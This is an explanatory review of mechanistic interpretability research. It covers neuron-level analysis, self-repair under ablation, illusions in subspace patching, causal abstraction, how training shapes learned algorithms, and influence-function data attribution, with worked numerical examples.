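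The sparsity figure has drawn the most specific criticism. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which handles every token. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule once the shared expert is counted. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons.

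Both sides can be right, since a neuron can be easy to describe even in a model that uses hundreds of thousands of them at once. Tracing a pathway involves only the neurons that affect one particular behaviour, which may be far fewer than those needed to predict text in general. Their number also depends on the prompts, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

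Neurons' bad reputation may come partly from how researchers labelled them. Automated labels usually describe the text that activates a neuron, but the neuron affects later layers only through its output, which is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. This neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". Someone relying on that description would probably conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts, passwords and scripture, even though it promotes the same word in both cases.

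Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept their meaning. Facts were still spread across neurons. It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

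The choice of unit also depends on its intended use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with methods that need extra training. Neurons worked about as well for steering a model's behaviour, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such practical comparisons may soon matter more than the search for a complete set of parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-standing focus on fully decomposing models towards uses such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

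## Why can an intervention still support the wrong explanation?

Suppose an output is on whenever component A or component B is on, and both are on for some input. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both turns the output off.

Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness therefore need separate tests. Patching can test whether a component is sufficient by restoring it, and whether it is necessary by corrupting it. Neither test can establish that the component is unique, meaning that no other set of components would also be sufficient. In the example, A is sufficient but neither necessary nor unique. Uniqueness is the hardest to establish because the researcher has to search for other sufficient sets rather than test one candidate.

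### Self-repair

In the example, B does the same thing whether or not A is there, but some components of language models change what they do when another component is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer can spread to later ones.

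Later layers were compensating for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the logit of the same answer by more than it normally did. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss accounted for 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout during training explained the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but DeepMind trained the model that McGrath and colleagues studied without dropout.

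A small total effect can also have more than one cause. Suppose a component passes on an input signal u as x = u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is the contribution of a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels x, so y is 0 whether or not the researcher ablates x by setting it to 0. If f is instead 0 when x is intact and u when x is ablated, y is u with or without the ablation. Ablating x has no effect on the output in either network, even though x is always cancelled in the first and normally supplies the entire output in the second.

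Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair of individual attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. It was incomplete and erratic, and for some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Part of the repair did not come from another component taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, the logit changes by

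(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) − (S/S′) × (the head's direct effect).

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head removes 0.51, but the rescaling adds 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, resampling its output reduced the divisor 91% of the time, while setting the output to zero reduced it every time. For another head in the last layer, where no later component could compensate, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's contribution to that logit had been positive.

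McGrath and colleagues ask whether, when self-repair occurs, the component responsible for an answer is the layer that produces it in the intact model or the layers that would replace that one. That depends on the purpose. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires finding the components that were active on that run, while removing a dangerous ability requires finding the backups too.

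### The subspace illusion

Redundancy can hide a component that matters. An intervention can also make a component that contributes nothing in ordinary runs seem important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction rather than a whole component.

Patching along a direction changes only an activation's component along that direction. This can change the output as intended only if the two prompts have different values along the direction and later parts of the network respond to those values. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but which has no effect on later parts of the network. The other is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.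 Patching either one alone does nothing, but patching along the diagonal halfway between them can change the output as intended.

The paper's toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Here h₁ is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, h₂ is dormant because it is normally 0 for every input, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. In the (h₁, h₂) plane, these inputs give the points (5, 0) and (1, 0). Patching along the 45° diagonal moves (1, 0) parallel to the diagonal until its projection onto the diagonal matches that of (5, 0), which puts it at (3, 2). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would also give 5, but the diagonal route carries no signal when the network runs normally, because h₂ stays at 0.

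Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, with the aim of making the model prefer the repeated name. They looked at the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that send information about name order and the heads that use it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in it that seemed to carry name order:

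| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Fall after removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | Not applicable |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the token's vector after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the entire MLP slightly improved the model's performance. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that cannot influence later layers. Such components exist because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least three quarters of its dimensions disconnected from later layers. The direction in the token's vector kept nearly all its effect without any such component, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine.

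The same geometry may explain an earlier finding that facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them. Such an edit makes a small change to one layer's weights so that the model states a different fact, such as a new city for a landmark. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to this kind of edit, so the edit can work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the layer already stored the fact.

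### What remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend alignment search, which several of them had developed. They accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion", and argue that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks how much of the patch's effect remains. In the toy network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

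This calculation depends on whether we rescale the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the original and so weakens the patch. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, and the genuine direction passes. But the diagonal then passes too, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output, and trimming either vector leaves that direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's 1.8. The test therefore fails to separate them in either version, as Wu and colleagues' broader argument would suggest. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions in the MLP can affect later layers.

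Wu and colleagues also argue that calling one route genuine is arbitrary. One can describe the toy network's hidden values with rotated axes, so that the diagonal carries the signal, and of the other two axes, one is disconnected and one is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in a transformer the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The two groups also disagree about the strength of the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They had seen accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components can contribute to one signal. For example, three components that each removed half the difference would together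 reverse the answer.

Researchers agree on what patching the direction does, but disagree about whether a route that only the patch activates belongs in an explanation of the model. Wu and colleagues would count it as a discovery about latent causal structure, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network could be made to do. The claim that this MLP normally sends later heads information about which name came first is much harder to defend, because transplanting all its activations does not transfer that information. One could reply that the MLP holds the information twice, in two directions whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues show that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but find it implausible that MLPs between communicating components would so regularly contain such pairs.

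### Steering

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, such as towards refusing requests. In the toy network, h₂ would work very well as a steering vector because adding 2 to it raises the output by 4 for any input. But h₂ never varies in ordinary runs, so it explains none of the differences between their outputs. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

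Joshi and colleagues cite cases of the reverse mismatch, in which a probe accurately reads a concept from a direction but steering along that direction does not reliably change behaviour.

Steering often works only when researchers amplify the vector far beyond its usual size. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. In five of the seven families of open models studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of this pattern 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Unlike self-repair, this correction happens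 without any ablation.

The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. If it does the same to steering vectors, the strength a vector needs to have an effect depends partly on how the next layer changes it, so that strength is a poor measure of how much the model relies on that direction.

Interventions on part of a network almost always create unfamiliar states. Even patching h₃ in the toy network produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces because h₁ and h₃ are normally equal. An unfamiliar state therefore does not by itself discredit a result. The diagonal patch is misleading because it works by pushing h₂ outside its normal range. Researchers can check for this by comparing patched activations with those from ordinary prompts. A claim that the model uses a direction is stronger if the direction also varies with the concept on ordinary prompts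 and removing that variation changes the behaviour. However, self-repair can mask the change.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Even if a researcher avoids these problems and finds an algorithm that passes every interchange intervention, another algorithm might pass too. Méloux and colleagues could check this because their XOR network was small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two algorithms. The first computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks whether both results are true. The second computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", then checks whether either is true. When A is 1 and B is 0, the intermediate results are 1 and 1 in the first algorithm but 0 and 1 in the second.

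They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. Starting from the two algorithms, they tried matching the intermediate steps to different groups of neurons and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

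The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, even though they had only three neurons each.

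These totals probably overstate how many distinct explanations there are. A circuit counts even if it includes a neuron it doesn't need, so many of the 85 may be slight variations on one another. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so rival explanations have few chances to differ in their predictions. But the two algorithms differ in their intermediate steps, and both passed a strict causal test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm.

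### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues required each step of an algorithm to correspond to particular neurons. Alignment search also allows directions that combine neurons. The definition of causal abstraction is much broader and allows a researcher to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with any reversible function φ, called an alignment map. The researcher could then swap some of those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

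Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on φ, any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that performs it, provided that:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would lead to each possible output.
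- The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

These are mild assumptions for a large language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

The theorem holds because φ can carry out the algorithm itself. Since activations identify the input exactly, φ can act as a lookup table. In the earlier network that added three numbers, swapping x + y from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] should give 14. An unrestricted φ could identify the two inputs from their activations and supply whatever activations lead to an output of 14, even if no part of the network held x + y.

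Sutter and colleagues then tested whether they could find such maps in practice, using small reversible neural networks as φ on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models were given sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then gives the other person's name. With a sufficiently complex φ, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex φ scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

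The choice of φ also affected conclusions about where a network holds information. In a small network that compared two pairs of items, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, which made the relevant variables seem harder to manipulate there. The difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

### Restrictions, new inputs and equivalent answers

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, but this could miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable this way. However, some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, storing a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. Allowing only linear maps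 is also not a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Researchers never settled the same argument about how powerful a probe should be.

Testing on new inputs is more promising, since it doesn't require a prior view about how networks encode information. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own representation of name order should have worked for any names. However, the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the maps had done well on unseen sentences that reused familiar names.

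Researchers can also accept that several explanations fit and report the whole equivalence class. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, every available change to a text's sentiment also changes its topic, so researchers cannot tell which of the two a component tracks. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept similar ambiguity, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. The ambiguity is harmless as long as all the explanations agree about whatever the researcher needs to predict, but it matters if, for example, only one of them implies that a model will fail on longer sums.

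### When does a system implement a computation?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires that a physical system's states can be paired with the computation's states in the same order. Suppose a program goes through states P, Q and P, while a rock, which is always changing slightly, goes through physical states 1, 2 and 3. If P means "state 1 or state 3" and Q means "state 2", the rock counts as running the program.

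David Chalmers replied that a computation's states have parts, that each part must correspond to a part of the system, and that those parts must affect one another as the computation specifies. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea, holding that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after redefining the system's variables. They recognise that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because the matches it guarantees satisfy these causal requirements.

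They illustrate this with two circuits for a task that psychologists give to children and animals. Each circuit receives two pairs of items and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The first circuit checks each pair and compares the results. The second checks only the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four items. The result for the second pair can still be worked out, because that pair matches if and only if the check on the first pair agrees with the final answer. If the variables are redefined to include this result, the second circuit also implements the first circuit's algorithm. But intervening on the result then requires rewiring part of the circuit, not just setting one value.

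For a single, precisely defined behaviour, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the rival implements the algorithm. The redefined variables let a researcher control the circuit in terms of the algorithm's steps, which is much of what people want from a causal explanation. The choice of map matters more when predicting behaviour in new situations. A child who has learned to check each pair of shapes or faces should also succeed with arrows if they can tell up from down, but nothing about the rival circuit supports that prediction.

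On this view, the best restriction on maps is the one that captures how the system itself handles new inputs, and it may differ between brains and neural networks. Geiger and colleagues argue that finding it requires understanding how the system learns.

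## What in training made the model learn its algorithm?

Experiments on a finished network can show that GPT-2 small suppresses a repeated name, but not why training produced this behaviour. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that ignoring training also makes the finished network easier to misread. Saphra compares this mistake to the old European belief that other birds raised cuckoo chicks out of hospitality. People recognised that the birds were being tricked only after biologists considered how the behaviour had evolved.

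### What a network's history can reveal

A structure in a trained network may be essential to what the network does, a leftover that was useful only early in training, or a side effect that never had a use. Ablation can't always distinguish these cases. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) describes how a leftover could look essential. If other components have learned to cancel its output, removing it disrupts them, even though the network might have worked just as well had the structure never formed.

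Researchers can use checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, to see when a structure appears in a model. If it appears shortly before an ability, the ability may depend on it. If it appears early and fades while the ability keeps improving, it is more likely to be a leftover from earlier in training. Some open models, including Pythia, come with checkpoints from throughout training, and Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several of its checkpoints.

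One of Saphra's own studies, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), shows why. It compared text classifiers that started from the same pretrained BERT model and learned from the same data. Only the random seed differed, which set the data order and the final layer's starting weights. The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test data, but some relied on shortcuts. For example, a classifier that looks only for shared words will accept that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but will also wrongly accept "The dog was scared by the cat".

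Juneja and colleagues then blended the weights of two classifiers at a time:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

The blends usually worked about as well as the originals when both classifiers used the same strategy, but had higher loss than the originals when the strategies differed. The classifiers therefore fell into clusters separated by loss barriers.

Different runs ended up in different clusters, but the finished models could not show whether the shortcut classifiers were stuck or just moving slowly towards the better cluster. The researchers therefore looked at checkpoints from a paraphrase task. Some runs near the edge of the shortcut cluster moved towards the better one, while runs near the centre of the shortcut cluster became more firmly attached to it. This suggests that some runs were stuck, at least for as long as training lasted.

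Watching a network train is still observation, though, and as Saphra concedes, "Causal claims require interventions!" Researchers have to change the training to rule out a confounder that causes both a structure and an ability.

### Suppressing a structure as it forms

Some of BERT's attention heads focus on words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training runs, Chen and colleagues saw this pattern emerge abruptly about 20,000 steps in, and the models' grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. Across models trained with different seeds, however, the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with that ability.

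To test whether grammar depended on the pattern, they trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_usual + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 50%.

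| Attention between linked words | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging the pattern throughout training made the models worse at grammar. This is better evidence than an ablation, because these models had all of training to find another method and did not find one as good. But the seven-point drop is only about twice its standard error, and 67% is well above chance, so the paper's conclusion that the pattern is "necessary" for grammatical ability is too strong. Chen and colleagues accept that the models eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar.

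It is also unclear why the penalty hurt grammar performance. The penalty discourages heads from moving information between the words whose relationship the grammar test examines, which could hurt performance whether or not a model needs specialised heads. A comparison run with an equal penalty on attention between unrelated words would help, though it couldn't fully separate the two explanations. Encouraging the attention pattern did not improve grammar performance and raised the loss considerably.

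Suppressing the pattern briefly did no harm and slightly lowered the loss, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. After long suppression, the pattern never showed its usual sudden rise, even once the penalty was gone. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rival strategy, which seemed to emerge about 6,000 steps into the suppressed runs, had taken its place. The penalty plays no part in the finished network, unlike the attention rate in the modular addition experiments, so any lasting effect must come from what the network learned.

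### Holding activations fixed throughout training

Researchers can also give a model part of a mechanism and see how the rest develops. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) did this with induction heads. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next token.

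Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image showing one of the two characters again. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could only answer reliably by using the earlier images and their labels. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

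They suspected that the model had to learn several parts that were of little use without one another. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this would cause a delay. Suppose a model predicts the product abc, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The pressure on a to increase is

(1 − abc) × bc.

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Each part learns slowly until the others have made some progress, and then they all speed up.

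Singh and colleagues "clamped" chosen activations to find the parts in the transformer. They overwrote these activations at every training step with the values a perfect version of that part would produce, while the rest of the model learned as usual. They kept one induction head in the second layer.

| What they supplied ready-made | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
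| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | A transition of about 75,000 iterations |
| Everything except copying the label | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Everything except matching the images in the second layer | More smoothly, with little sign of a plateau |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's computation, the matching of images and the copying of labels. This interaction also explained how the data affected training. Using more kinds of character slowed only the matching, and using more labels slowed only the copying, but either change delayed the transition. Checkpoints of the whole model could not have separated these effects because all three parts were developing at once.

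The experiment explains when the model learned the algorithm, but not why it learned this one rather than another. Singh and colleagues designed the task so that the model had to use the labels in the sequence. To study why a model learns one algorithm over another, researchers need training data that more than one algorithm can fit.

### Changing the data mixture

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on such data. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this example right by moving the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary verb (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing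 does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Qin and colleagues varied a second task, in which the model repeated a statement. In one arm, all of these statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupted the main one. In another arm, the extra clauses came at the end. A third arm had no repetition task. Every arm used the same 50 seeds.

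All the models scored 100% on new questions that fitted both rules. On questions that distinguished the rules, models trained with centre-embedded statements strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 models in either of the other arms learned that rule, though zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The centre-embedded statements weren't questions, so someone who examined only the examples of the task would have missed the cause.

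Mixed data gave less predictable results. When 10% of the repeated statements had their extra clauses at the end and the rest were centre-embedded, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule, and others kept switching between them. The results also depended on how many different sentence structures the centre-embedded statements had. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule.

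This is strong evidence about what in the data causes the behaviour. The evidence about the algorithm is weaker, because Qin and colleagues identified the rules from outputs, which makes "hierarchical rule" a black-box attribution. To establish what in training made a model learn an internal algorithm, researchers would need to combine this design with the interventions used to trace a pathway, and apply those interventions to every run.

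### How many runs does a comparison need?

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report a similar split between runs on a different task. They trained hundreds of transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs divided into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. When runs split this way, a single run may not be representative of the others, and the average of a few runs may not match any of them.

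An invented experiment shows how much more a larger number of runs can establish. A researcher trains 20 networks on data with a certain property and 20 on data without it, with a different seed for each network. With the property, 16 networks learn algorithm A. Without it, 5 do. The estimated effect is

16/20 − 5/20 = 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 0.13, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.29 to 0.81. The property almost certainly makes algorithm A more likely, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The property is neither necessary nor sufficient, since 5 networks without it learned the algorithm and 4 networks with it did not.

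Suppose the researcher had trained one network per arm. If the true rates of learning the algorithm are 80% with the property and 25% without it, there is a 60% chance that only the network with the property learns the algorithm, a 35% chance that both networks or neither learn it, and a 5% chance that only the network without the property does. Even the expected result would be weak evidence, because it would occur a quarter of the time if the property had no effect and half of all networks learned the algorithm.

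The larger experiment also bears on why a particular model learned its algorithm. If the rates are right, at most 25 of every 80 successful runs would have succeeded without the property, so at least 55, or 69%, succeeded because of it. To check a particular run, the researcher could repeat it without the property, keeping the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same order of data.

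Using many seeds doesn't remove differences that come with the property being tested. If the researcher creates the second arm by deleting examples, that arm also has less data or a different balance of topics. Deleting sentences with embedded clauses, for example, may also remove longer sentences. Settings such as the learning rate may suit one arm better because the researcher tuned them on it. Replacing the deleted examples with others of the same length, topic and difficulty removes some of these differences, but the researcher can't separate the property's effect from the effects of any that remain.

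As in the attention-rate experiment, leaving out failed runs or using an imperfect test for the algorithm could also distort the comparison. And if the researcher counts at a fixed training step, a property that only speeds up learning will look like one that determines what the network learns.

### Influence functions

In a real training set, researchers may not know which property to vary. They can try to find out with training-data attribution, which scores each training example for its effect on some measurement of the model. Influence functions, the best-known method, estimate without retraining how that measurement would change if an example were missing.

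Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Reducing the importance of one example z slightly would move this minimum. A first-order approximation gives the change in a measurement f when z is removed altogether:

Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

On the right, ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and removing z removes this gradient's contribution to training. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse converts the missing contribution into a change in the weights. ∇f(θ) then converts that change into a change in f. The measurement f can be the loss on a test question or the activity of one attention head.

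A simple example is a model with one weight θ, a loss of ½(θ − z)² and the training values 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their mean, 3. With f = θ and H = 1, the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by ⅓ × (3 − 6) = −1, giving 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it assumes a small change to the data and this one removes a third of it. With thousands of examples, the error would be negligible.

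For a neural network with 160 million weights, the Hessian has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the Hessian may have no inverse, in which case the formula has no unique answer. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates matched well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. Three things caused most of the mismatch. The formula describes a small move from the finished weights, whereas retraining starts from new ones. Damping holds the weights near where they were. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining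 includes the effect of further training. Approximating the formula caused much smaller errors.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how a finished model would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions much the same, rather than how it would change if retrained without that example. These estimates can help find mislabelled data. They are less useful for finding out why a network learned one algorithm rather than another, because the network may have settled on its algorithm early in training, and a small change to the finished weights won't undo that.

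### Retraining as the test

Retraining without the data directly tests whether the data made the model learn its algorithm. Barez and colleagues describe a systematic method called datamodels, which trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. This takes a great deal of compute. A method called TRAK approximates it with less compute, using gradients from a small number of trained models.

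Researchers can also use retraining to test attribution methods that need less compute. They remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the changes a method predicted and the actual changes. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is chance. On this test, *MAGIC* (2025), which differentiates through the steps of training, scored close to 1 when 1% of the data was removed and somewhat lower when 20% was. Earlier methods often scored below 0.4.

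High scores of this kind apply to one run with its randomness held fixed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should target the whole range of models that a dataset can produce. In one of its examples, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. For data that affects which algorithm a model learns, the equivalent is to measure how the data changes the share of runs that learn each algorithm, as in the two-arm experiment.

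In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to a mechanism and checked the results by retraining. They chose an induction head in each of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For f, they used the head's direct contribution to the correct next token in random repeated sequences, and they restricted the calculation to the head's own weights. In the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples from the period when the head emerged and selected the top 100,000.

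They then retrained the models. Leaving out the selected samples delayed or weakened the head's emergence, repeating them sped it up, and doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish. But other samples with the same repeated word sequences had a weaker effect, so repetition alone didn't explain the result.

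This is one of the clearest links so far between particular training data and a known component. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every arm, and they still began to form when 95% of the samples in the critical period were missing. The selected data affected how fast the heads developed, but not whether they developed. Training data can be redundant in the same way as components. If thousands of samples have the same effect, perhaps no small set of them is necessary.

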